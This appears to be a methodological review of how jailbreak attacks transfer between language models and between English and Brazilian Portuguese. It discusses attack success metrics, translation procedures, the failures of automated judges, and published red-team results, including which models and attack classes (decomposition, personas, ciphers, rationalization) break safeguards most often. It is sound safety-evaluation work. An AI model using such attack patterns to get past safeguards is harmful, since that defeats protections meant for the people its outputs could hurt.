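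CIPA also ignores how often an attack succeeds. An attack with a 1% success rate on every model would have the best possible CIPA despite being nearly harmless. The probability-guided attack and the cipher attack both score 0.16, although the first succeeds about twice as often. The reciprocal of 0.16 is about 6, so the score is roughly that of an attack that works equally well on six models and fails on the rest. The probability-guided attack came close to this pattern, with a success rate above 90% on six models and at most 5% on the other four.

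The transfer ratio can mislead when an attack rarely succeeds on the source model. The decomposition attack's ratio averaged 2.62, which suggests that its prompts worked far better on new models than on the ones they were written for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is better defended than the target, which is plausible, but a very low ASR on one source model probably explains much of it. In the fresh runs, the attack's ASR on the four source models was 49.5%, 37%, 15.5% and 2.5%. Dividing by 2.5% produces a large ratio even if the target's ASR is modest, and one such ratio can dominate the average. Dividing the average transferred ASR, 11%, by the average source ASR, 26%, gives about 0.44.

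The choice of models limits what the averages show about transfer between vendors. Two of the three targets, a Qwen and a Llama model, had a model from the same family among the four sources, so the averages mix transfer within a family with transfer between families. Xu and colleagues also don't report how often the targets answered the same requests when asked directly. The 43% for the probability-guided attack is therefore an upper limit on what the attack contributed, provided the attack rarely stops a target from answering a request it would otherwise have answered.

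### A transfer matrix for code generators

Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, studied a related problem, in which misleading text around an ordinary coding task leads a model to write insecure code. They rightly selected prompts before testing transfer, taking every prompt that had produced vulnerable code at least 25% of the time on one model and applying it word for word to the other three. They published the full matrix of transfer ratios, including the weak results.

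| Prompt found on | Tried on GPT-4 | Tried on GPT-3.5 | Tried on Code Llama | Tried on CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | – | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Code Llama | 0.70 | 0.82 | – | 0.95 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.65 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |

The layout is worth copying because it shows both directions of every pair. The ratio is 0.58 from GPT-4 to CodeT5+ and 0.65 in the other direction. The matrix also lets readers check the summary. Del Orbe and colleagues write that 83% of pairs exceed 0.60, but 11 of the 12 do, or 92%.

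Their significance test is harder to defend. It compares each ratio with a "50% chance baseline", as if a prompt with no effect would transfer half the time. That would make sense for guessing the result of a coin toss, but a ratio of two success rates has no natural midpoint at 0.5. If a prompt had no effect on the target, the target would produce vulnerable code at its usual rate, so the expected ratio would be

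baseline on the target ÷ ASR on the source

The usual rates were 0% for both GPT models, 2% for CodeT5+ and 12% for Code Llama. The ratio for transfer to a GPT model should therefore be compared with zero. The comparison value for transfer to Code Llama could be as high as 0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48, if the prompt only just met the 25% threshold on its source model. Every ratio in the matrix exceeds these values, so the prompts probably affected the other models. The 50% test was too strict for some pairs and roughly right for others by accident.

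Ratios alone also don't show how many attacks succeeded. Across all adversarial prompts, CodeT5+ produced vulnerable code 22.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 68.7%. If the selected prompts resembled the rest, the ratio from CodeT5+ to GPT-3.5 would be about 3, and the reverse about 0.33. The published values are 0.78 and 0.65. Selecting strong prompts may explain the difference, but nobody can check without the underlying counts. A good matrix would give successes and attempts in every cell, with a baseline row underneath.

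The models are also old. Del Orbe and colleagues used versions available in December 2024, and CodeT5+ and Code Llama date from 2023. Del Orbe and colleagues attribute the high ratios to a weakness in the attention mechanism that all these models share, but they did not vary that mechanism, and overlapping training data would explain the ratios equally well. The matrix is useful for reporting results but provides little evidence about the code generators of late 2026.

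### The same attacks on frontier models

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 fixed attack prompts, each with a slot for the request, on four vendors' newest models. They assembled 1,000 of the prompts at random from a pool of 67 mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester specified the other 500. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A prompt counted as a "universal jailbreak" on a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of these five areas.

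| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Plain requests answered, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baselines are low even though a request counted as answered if any of ten attempts succeeded, so almost all of the difference between the models comes from how they respond to the attacks. Techniques that succeed hundreds of times against one vendor's product can fail every time against another's.

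This test had no source model, so it did not strictly measure transfer. The attacks came from many public sources, and nobody had first shown that a particular one worked on a particular model. The results can still be read as a transfer test by treating Grok 4.5 as the source. None of the 448 jailbreaks that were universal on Grok 4.5 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but transfer to Gemini 3.1 Pro was common. Of the same 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal on one of Grok and Gemini and 231 on the other, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same area.

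Newer versions did not always do better. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other area. Some techniques raised the attack success rate in every area on both Grok and Gemini, while others raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks succeeds, the true share of working attacks could still be about 0.3%, by a standard 95% bound. Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million valid combinations of their techniques, so a result of zero is compatible with roughly 300,000 working ones. They also left out dynamic attacks, which they expect to be more effective against the best-defended models.

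The results also call for caution because the automated judge missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall, and 33% of those about biology, on a sample that people had labelled. If it missed biology jailbreaks at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. This weakens the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology. However, filters are a more likely explanation for that finding, since they blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests to Grok.

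FAR.AI also converts the results into the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for each of the other two models. These figures depend heavily on the method. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, while an alternative calculation by Timm and colleagues gives $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but a jailbreak needed to work in only one area to count as universal.

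The later *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, covers newer models and estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports give 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These per-attempt estimates cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a broader measure, the Safety Index. It combines five tests into one score that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Only one of the five, AA-Safety-Adversarial, was built to check whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. A model can therefore score well overall and still be weak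 against a particular pattern, or resist every attack but lose points for refusing harmless questions.

The index does not test transfer itself either, since it has no source model and does not follow individual patterns across models. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their makers' own interfaces but runs open models locally without safety classifiers, which imitates what a motivated attacker could do with each. A gap between a closed and an open model may therefore come from the filters. To find out whether a pattern transfers between the models themselves, an assessor would have to test the open model against a closed one whose filters are switched off, which usually only the vendor can arrange.

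## Testing the same pattern in English and Brazilian Portuguese

Testing a pattern in another language, unlike testing it on another model, requires changing its wording. A different result may therefore come from the model, the translation or the judge who grades the answers. To tell which, testers hold the model and its settings fixed, check the translation before running any tests, and check the judge separately in each language.

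### Translating the pattern and the requests

The tester translates the pattern and each request separately, once each, and then combines them. The pattern then has the same wording in every Portuguese prompt that uses it, and each request has the same wording with or without the pattern. A translator who worked on whole prompts might make the same request blunt in one prompt and vague in another, and the tester could mistake the difference for an effect of the pattern.

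Refusal rates can also depend on which part of a prompt is in which language. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split harmful requests into an instruction (such as "write a script") and the harmful task itself. They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish and left the other in English. On Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish. On GPT-5.4-mini the differences were under 2 points, and on the two models in the main analysis they were about 5 points at most and not statistically significant. The Mistral result came from an exploratory extension, but it is reason enough to record the language of each part.

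Separately translated pieces can fit together badly. Portuguese articles and adjectives agree with the gender of a noun, so a pattern that reads well around one request may be ungrammatical around the next. Zhou and colleagues also assembled their prompts from machine-translated pieces. When they translated the pieces back into English, the results resembled the originals about as closely as they did for whole sentences. But their measure compares strings of letters, not meanings, so a person should still read the assembled prompts.

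Some models refuse to translate harmful text. GPT-4o declined one of 300 requests in a check by Zhou and colleagues, and Ferreira and Hayashi chose a Mistral model as translator because its safety training is less restrictive. Refusals are easy to notice, but it is a bigger problem for the test if the translator turns a specific harmful request into a general question without flagging the change, because the target model may then give a harmless answer.

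Brazilian speakers should check the translation for both meaning and register. One reviewer can compare the English and Portuguese versions while another, who has not seen the English, reads the Portuguese and describes the request. Translators must also choose between the everyday "você" and the deferential "o senhor" for the English "you". A role-play pattern that relies on authority may lose its force if they choose the wrong one. Requests written for Portugal, such as those of Silva and colleagues, need the same check, because a mobile phone is a "telemóvel" there and a "celular" in Brazil.

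*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 97% agreement between its machine translations and annotators who proofread 100 randomly chosen prompts in each language. Checking a sample is reasonable for requests, because an error in one request spoils only one pair. Reviewers should check the pattern itself word by word, because an error there spoils every pair. Even a 3% error rate in the requests can matter in a small test, since that is one or two pairs in 50.

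Automated checks are a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each assembled prompt kept the intent of the original, and it rejected 24 English copyright prompts that were identical to their originals. When one version of a request fails a check, the tester has to drop the other versions too, and some categories can lose more requests than others. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests and analysed 190, which included none of the 45 copyright requests and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. Testers should report which requests they dropped, because the results no longer represent the original set.

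### Literal translation or local adaptation

Testers sometimes want a single prompt to be both a faithful translation and natural to Brazilians, with local names and institutions, but these aims can conflict.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Translators were instructed to keep personal names unchanged. But the paper lists English names among the limitations, because they turn a translated prompt into a mixture of languages, and recommends adapting names, places and literary references to each culture.

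Adaptation can change the request itself, however. A tester might replace American cheques in a fraud request with Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. This makes the Portuguese prompt more realistic, but the model may have less information about Pix, or a filter may not recognize the name. If the English version still mentions cheques, the tester has changed the scenario as well as the language. Even an unchanged request can be harmless in another country. The reviewers of the Cantonese prompts, who worked in Canada, point out that a copyright request about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test there because the copyright had expired.

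The literal translation should be the main test because it changes the least. The tester can then add the Pix scenario as a second set, in both Portuguese and English. An English prompt about Pix may sound odd, but it keeps the comparison between languages fair.

### When a pattern depends on English wording

Wordplay and spelling devices often do not survive translation, so the tester has to decide how to handle them. Vij and colleagues told their translators to leave ciphers, computer code and file names untouched. This is sensible for code, but if a cipher contains the harmful request, that request stays in English while the rest of the prompt is in Portuguese.

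A tester who keeps the English fragment should report the result as a test of a mixed-language prompt. Rebuilding the device with Portuguese words creates a new pattern of the same class, and its results belong in a separate row. If no Portuguese version makes sense, the tester should enter "no equivalent" rather than 0%, which would suggest that the model's Portuguese safeguards had stopped the attack.

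A pattern without a Portuguese equivalent can still threaten a Portuguese-language service, because anyone in Brazil can paste in the English original. The tester should also try the English original on that service.

### Four cells

A complete test includes both the pattern and a direct-request baseline in each language. The figures here are invented and assume 100 requests.

| | English | Portuguese | Difference |
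|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| Request with the pattern | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Added by the pattern | 36 points | 38 points | 2 points |

With only the middle row, a tester would report that the pattern works 12 points better in Portuguese. The top row shows that the model is already 10 points weaker in Portuguese when nobody uses a pattern. To separate the two effects, the tester subtracts one gain from the other:

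(P₁ − P₀) − (E₁ − E₀)

where P and E are the success rates in Portuguese and English, 1 means with the pattern and 0 without it. Here the result is 38 − 36 = 2 points. The model's Portuguese safeguards need attention in general, and the pattern is about equally effective in both languages.

How the two languages compare depends somewhat on the scale. Measured as a share of the room left above the baseline, as Ivanova did, the pattern's gain was 36 ÷ 96, or 38%, in English and 38 ÷ 86, or 44%, in Portuguese, so the pattern looks stronger in Portuguese on this scale. Both calculations are valid, and a report that gives all four rates lets readers do both.

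If the pattern fails in Portuguese, the tester needs to know whether the model resisted it or could not follow it. The tester can easily check by putting a harmless request into the Portuguese pattern. A model that plays the role for a cake recipe but refuses for a fraud scheme can follow the translated pattern. Bunn and colleagues likewise score whether a model understood a prompt's intent separately from whether it complied, so that they don't count confusion as safety.

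### Running the pairs and grading the answers

Each request keeps the same identifier across all four cells. The tester runs the cells in random order over the same period, because otherwise a vendor could update the model between the English and Portuguese runs. Running each of 50 requests five times still tests only 50 requests, so any calculation of uncertainty should group the runs by request.

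Using the same length limit for both languages can bias the comparison. When Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), 10% of one model's answers were cut off, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language configurations. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens nearly removed the problem. Portuguese often needs more tokens than English for the same content, so a tight limit could cut off harmful details only in the Portuguese answers.

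The language of the answer can matter separately from the language of the prompt. In one experiment in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models had to answer either in English or in the language of a web page. Answering in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4% according to one judge, and from 48.7% to 54.1% according to another. The tester should therefore record when a model answers a Portuguese prompt in English.

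Graders can see what language an answer is in, so they can't be completely blind to the language condition. The tester can still hide the automated judge's verdict and the result the team expects. If the graders are bilingual, the tester can also show each answer either in its original language or in translation, chosen at random, so that a Portuguese text may have started out as English. This makes the blinding stricter but introduces translation errors into the grading.

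An automated judge may also refuse to grade an answer. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of six safety items regardless of the answer, and that eight of their earlier reports had silently omitted those items. If a judge refused more often in one language, the two success rates would cover different sets of requests. The judge's refusals should be counted separately, and people should grade the answers it refused to score.

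### The University of São Paulo study

In 2026 Ferreira and Hayashi, of the University of São Paulo, used two of the four cells to compare English and Brazilian Portuguese. They took 50 attacks written in everyday language, had the Mistral model translate them into Portuguese, and sent each version once to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A person checked the translations and found no significant errors.

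A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the answers. It was told to count an attack as successful if the answer gave harmful content or dangerous instructions or creatively got around the tested model's protections, and as a failure if the tested model refused, redirected the user or gave only safe general information. Ferreira and Hayashi then reviewed the answers by hand.

| Category | Prompts | English, judge | English, after review | Portuguese, judge | Portuguese, after review |
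|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Violence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Malware | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five other categories | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The judge found an attack success rate of 8% in both languages. After human review, the rate was 10% in English and 16% in Portuguese. The judge had missed 1 of 5 successes in English and 4 of 8 in Portuguese, which hid the difference between the languages.

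In the missed answers, the model typically declined the literal request and then supplied substantial related material as fiction, education or a hypothetical case, with disclaimers before or after it. The judge treated the disclaimers as a refusal. Refusals in Portuguese tended to be wordier, and their explanations and alternatives sometimes included harmful content.

Ferreira and Hayashi suspect that the judge is tuned mainly to the way models answer in English. They may be right, but the judge made the same kind of mistake in English. It may be equally lenient toward long answers full of disclaimers in any language, and more of the Portuguese answers may have been like that. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the Portuguese answers differed from the English ones in content as well as language.

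The study also did not include plain requests without the attack wording. Even if the gap between 10% and 16% is real, it could come from generally weaker safeguards against harmful requests in Portuguese, with the attack wording adding nothing.

### Testing the difference with McNemar's test

The 50 prompts are pairs, so results should be compared within each pair. Totals alone can mislead. Menezes and colleagues found that two Brazilian models each wrongly refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but none of the same ones, so the models differed on 34 requests despite their equal refusal rates.

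McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two results differ. Let b be the number of prompts that succeeded only in Portuguese and c the number that succeeded only in English. If language made no difference, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

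p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where n = b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

Ferreira and Hayashi did not publish b and c, but their categories set limits. Hacking had three successes in Portuguese and one in English, so at least two prompts succeeded only in Portuguese. Harmful content and weapons add one each. The single success in the violence category was in English only. That makes at least 4 prompts for Portuguese and 1 for English, and with this split

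p = 2 × (1 + 5) ÷ 32 = 0.375

A fair coin would produce a split this uneven more than a third of the time. Any other split that fits the table gives a larger p-value, up to 0.58 for the split of 8 against 5 that would result if no prompt succeeded in both languages.

The exact test is known to be cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the mid-p variant, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they calculated. Here it gives a p-value of 0.375 − 5/32 = 0.22 at best, still far from significant.

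The language gap is therefore unproved. With five differing prompts the exact test could not have reached significance anyway, since even a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.0625. But the result does not show that the two languages are equally safe either, because the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. A standard formula estimates how many pairs a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting one:

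pairs ≈ [1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)]² ÷ d²

where s is the share of pairs that differ and d is the difference between the two success rates. With d = 0.06, as in São Paulo, and s = 0.10, the answer is about 215 pairs. If s is 0.26, the highest value the table allows, it is about 560.

The same test can be applied to the judge, which missed one success in English and four in Portuguese. One miss in each language was in the hacking category. If those two misses were on the same prompt, the split is 3 to 0 and p = 0.25. If not, it is 4 to 1 and p is again 0.375. The judge missed four times as many successes in Portuguese, but five misses are too few to measure how much worse judges are in that language. The result is still a reason to check judges in Portuguese.

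### What larger studies of judges found

Bigger studies confirm that automated judges make different errors in different languages, although they provide little evidence about Portuguese. In the joint exercise described by Vij and colleagues, human reviewers checked an automated judge in ten languages. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, including Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and French (8.3%). Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them.

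The most common reason was the one from São Paulo, an answer that opens with a warning and then gives harmful content anyway. This finding draws on thousands of prompts, so it is much better evidence that disclaimers mislead judges. It also happened in English, which supports the view that the form of the answer is at least part of the problem.

An automated judge can agree with people on most answers and still miss many successful attacks, because most answers are refusals, which are easy to recognize. The São Paulo judge agreed with the human reviewers on 46 of the 50 Portuguese answers (92%) but missed half of the successful attacks. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that its automated judge agreed with people on more than 92% of 1,280 answers, averaged across ten languages, but that figure doesn't show how many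 successful attacks the judge missed.

Researchers can isolate the effect of language by showing a judge the same answer in several languages. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026) translated English answers into five languages and gave them to six judges, including Llama 3.3 70B. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On violence and other overt harms, the Llama judge's alpha was 0.99 for whether an answer was a refusal and 0.79 for whether it was safe.

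Llama 3.3's score for safety fell to 0.51 on advice in regulated fields such as finance, although its raw agreement was 98%. These figures suggest that it can recognize a plain refusal in many languages. They are weaker evidence of how it handles answers like those that misled it in São Paulo, because the answers about overt harms were mostly refusals and standard disclaimers.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report worse results across 25 languages. They gave five judges correct answers to tasks such as mathematics and summarization, so a perfect judge would have approved every one. Consistency across languages averaged about 0.3 on a similar scale, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.07 to 0.24 on yes-or-no verdicts. The summarization task included Portuguese, but none of the tasks concerned safety.

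*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five open moderation systems with individual native speakers on hate speech in eleven languages, including Portuguese. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Judges of jailbreaks may do better, because hate speech depends more on tone and context than a set of fraud instructions does.

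### Correcting for the judge

Ferreira and Hayashi propose translating all answers into English and giving them to one judge. This removes the language of the text as a cause of error, and if the judge also grades the Portuguese originals, a tester can see which verdicts change. But the translator may soften an answer, drop a detail that made it usable or lose the tone. *Apertus* (2025) describes a moderation tool that did not flag a rough but joking exchange in Brazilian slang. After translation into English, the exchange's violence score rose by 0.90. A Brazilian reader might well consider the English verdict wrong.

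Translation also can't fix a judge that mistakes disclaimers for refusals in English. The judge should be instructed to check whether the answer contains usable harmful content anywhere, and to assess refusal separately. Zhou and colleagues had people check 185 answers and found that both of their automated judges agreed with the human reviewers more often about refusal than about unsafe compliance. If the judge's instructions change, results in the two languages are comparable only if both are judged with the new version. Menezes and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which the choice of judge instructions changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 points.

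Native speakers avoid translation errors and understand slang, hints and local references, but they are slower and more expensive, and they make mistakes too. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. At least two people should grade each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Having people grade translations saves money but mixes translation errors with grading errors. For *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), annotators read all answers in Korean, including those translated from other languages. An automated judge's agreement with them ranged from 100% for Korean to 70% for Swahili, and some of that drop may come from the translations.

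The remaining option is to keep the automated judge and calibrate it in each language. People grade a sample, the tester calculates the judge's detection rate (the share of real successes it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of failures it counts as successes), and then corrects the total:

corrected ASR = (judged ASR − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the São Paulo figures for Portuguese and no false alarms, this gives 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 16%. The match is guaranteed because the same review produced both numbers. But a detection rate estimated from only eight successes is nearly useless for new answers. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 22% to 78%, so a judged ASR of 8% could correspond to a true ASR anywhere from 10% to 37%. To collect 50 confirmed successes at a true rate of 16%, people would have to grade about 310 answers. The calibration may also fail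 for a different pattern, such as one that produces more disclaimers.

Taking a vote among several judges, as Fu and Liu suggest, makes verdicts more consistent across languages, but it does not help if all the judges count a disclaimer as a refusal.

For a small test, human grading is better. Fifty requests in four cells make 200 answers per run, which two Brazilian reviewers who read English well can grade in full. For a larger test, an automated judge can grade every answer while people check all the successes it reports and a random sample of the failures, sampled at the same rate in both languages. Checking for missed successes only in Portuguese could raise the measured success rate in Portuguese but not in English, so the grading itself would create a gap between the languages.

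## What tests in Portuguese and other languages have found

Silva and Westphall published a test of two Brazilian models in September 2026. One gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests in Portuguese, and the other to 5%. Each model's rate in English was within about 6 percentage points of its rate in Portuguese. Whether safeguards are weaker in Portuguese than in English therefore depends on the model, and the published tests cover only some of the models that Brazilians use.

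### Plain requests in thirteen languages

Silva and Westphall, of the Federal University of Santa Catarina, tested eight assistants, each adapted to one language, with two each for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. Before the analysis, they labelled one model in each pair weak and the other strong, based on how recent it was and how well its developer had documented its safety training. They added Llama 3.1 8B as an English reference. Each of the nine models received the same 313 harmful requests in thirteen languages. Excluding the translations that failed a quality check left 4,021 attempts per model and 36,189 in all.

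The researchers stated three hypotheses in advance. The first was that attacks succeed more often the further the request's language is from the language the model was adapted to. They took the distances from URIEL+, a database of linguistic features, which puts Portuguese 0.32 from Italian, 0.41 from English and 0.53 from Norwegian. The second hypothesis was that attacks succeed less often in languages in which the model is more specialized. The third was that distance predicts attack success better than specialization does when both are in the same statistical model.

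"Specialized" here means good at reading the language. The score combines a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice comprehension test with how often its answers matched those it gave in its own language. A model could score well without any safety training in the language.

A machine translator produced the prompts, and an automated check flagged 148 translations as doubtful. A language model reviewed these, kept 100 and rejected 48, of which 30 were Finnish or Ukrainian. Nobody checked its decisions by hand. The answers were translated back into English before an automated judge scored them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) did not translate answers back because its judge was more accurate on untranslated ones in preliminary tests.

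To separate the effects of distance and specialization, Silva and Westphall used a mixed-effects logistic model:

log(π ÷ (1 − π)) = α + δ + β₁D + β₂S + u + v

Here π is the probability of an unsafe answer, and π ÷ (1 − π) is the odds of one. α is a constant and δ is the general level of the model under test. D is distance and S is specialization, both in standard deviations. The last two terms, u and v, account for some requests and languages being easier to attack than others.

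All three hypotheses failed. The coefficient for distance, β₁, was −0.117 (odds ratio 0.89), so each additional standard deviation of distance went with 11% lower odds of an unsafe answer, not higher. The coefficient for reading, β₂, was 1.135 (odds ratio 3.11), so better reading went with about three times the odds of an unsafe answer. This was the larger of the two effects.

But combining all models into a single coefficient hides opposite patterns. For Sabiá-3, the safer Brazilian model, attacks succeeded somewhat more often in distant languages (a rank correlation of 0.52) and less often in languages it read well (−0.67). For Sagui-7B, the weaker one, both correlations had the opposite sign (−0.53 and 0.86). The three models with the lowest success rates all had positive correlations with distance, and the other five had negative ones. With only thirteen languages per model, the correlations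 are uncertain, but they suggest that distance affects attack success differently depending on how well defended the model is.

Sagui-7B gave unsafe answers to 98% of requests in English but only 9% in Swahili, probably because it could not write a usable answer in Swahili. Sabiá-3's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% in English to 36% in Swahili, apparently because it could answer in Swahili but could not reliably recognize the harm.

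### English and Portuguese side by side

The paper's results by language also allow a direct comparison of English and Portuguese on all nine models.

| Model | Adapted to | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B | Portuguese | 98% | 92% |
| Sabiá-3 | Portuguese | 1% | 5% |
| LLaMAntino-2 | Italian | 65% | 67% |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA | Italian | 1% | 9% |
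| GPT-SW3 | Swedish | 73% | 35% |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 | Swedish | 72% | 20% |
| BgGPT-7B | Bulgarian | 94% | 84% |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2 | Bulgarian | 11% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English (reference) | 3% | 10% |

Of the nine models, four resisted attacks less well in Portuguese than in English, four resisted them better, and one did equally well in both. The three models with an attack success rate below 5% in English all did worse in Portuguese, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The four that did better in Portuguese were all poorly defended in English, and the two Swedish models among them may have done better only because they wrote Portuguese badly.

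The gap for Sabiá-3 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Its rates correspond to about 17 unsafe answers in Portuguese and between 2 and 4 in English. Even in the least favourable case, where no request succeeded in both languages, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01. The gaps for ANITA and Llama 3.1 are even clearer. Machine translation could account for part of these gaps, since all requests and answers except the English ones went through it.

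Sabiá-3 is also not unusually weak in Portuguese. Its rates in the other languages were mostly between 3% and 8%, so English is the outlier. The model seems to refuse most reliably in English, even though it was made for Brazilians.

Silva and Westphall conclude that the model matters more than linguistic distance, and the table supports them, with Portuguese success rates ranging from 5% to 92% across models. But the weak and strong models also differ in size, base model, training data and means of access, so the study can't establish why Sabiá-3 was safer than Sagui-7B. Both models date from 2024, and Maritaca AI has since released Sabiá-4.

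The study also provides little evidence on whether crafted attack patterns carry over. Its title refers to jailbreaks, but it used plain requests and changed only their language, so it measured the direct-request baseline in each language.

### Newer open models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested more recent open models in up to 60 languages. They used translated templates to turn each of 200 harmful English requests into several versions in every language. An automated judge found that Olmo 3.1 complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7% of the translated versions on average. Llama 3.3 70B complied less often with the translated versions (5.3%) than with the originals (13.0%). Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS complied with at most 0.5% of either set.

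In Portuguese, Olmo complied with 4.0% of requests, Llama with 2.9%, Qwen with 0.4% and GPT-OSS with 0.2%. Olmo complied much less often in Portuguese than in the average language, and Llama complied less often in Portuguese than in English. The English requests kept their original wording, while those in other languages were rebuilt from templates, so rewording may explain some of the differences.

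Neuwinger and colleagues also show why results for plain requests cannot replace results with adversarial patterns. They put some of their requests, which were adapted to local cultures, inside jailbreaks. Averaged over languages, Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model, complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and 24.6% of those inside jailbreaks. Qwen3.5 complied with about 0.1% or less of either kind. Both models would have looked safe in a test of plain requests like the one from Santa Catarina.

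### Classes of attack in Portuguese

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), from the Federal University of Goiás, is the closest published test of whether adversarial prompt patterns carry over into Portuguese. It describes a "selective safety trap", in which models protect some minority groups from hateful content much better than others. The benchmark has 25,981 attacks in English and 17,980 in Portuguese, all asking for hate speech. The researchers ran every attack on 14 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

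Each attack belongs to one of four classes. In English, the average success rates were about 61% for disguised text, 70% for personas, 77% for step-by-step decomposition and 93% for "logical rationalization", which presents the hateful claim as an exercise in analysis. Brito and colleagues write that the weaknesses in Portuguese mirror those in English. As in English, the models resisted disguised text moderately well and mostly failed against decomposition and logical rationalization. The Portuguese rates appear only in a chart.

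If the two rankings were unrelated, the four classes would fall into the same order one time in 24, so the match is modest evidence that what works best in English also works best in Portuguese. Part of the match could come from the method, because one model wrote all the attacks and the same three judges graded the answers in both languages. A class that this model writes well, or that these judges treat strictly, would rank high in both.

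The benchmark can't show whether a particular pattern transfers, because the Portuguese attacks are not translations of the English ones. Brito and colleagues started from hate speech written separately in each language, since an insult may lose its meaning in translation, and then generated a new prompt for each example. This is a sensible way to test hate speech, but the attacks in the two languages share only a general idea. The two sets also cover different groups, 13 in English and 9 in Portuguese, so their overall success rates aren't comparable. The benchmark also included no plain requests for comparison, so it can't show how much each class of attack added.

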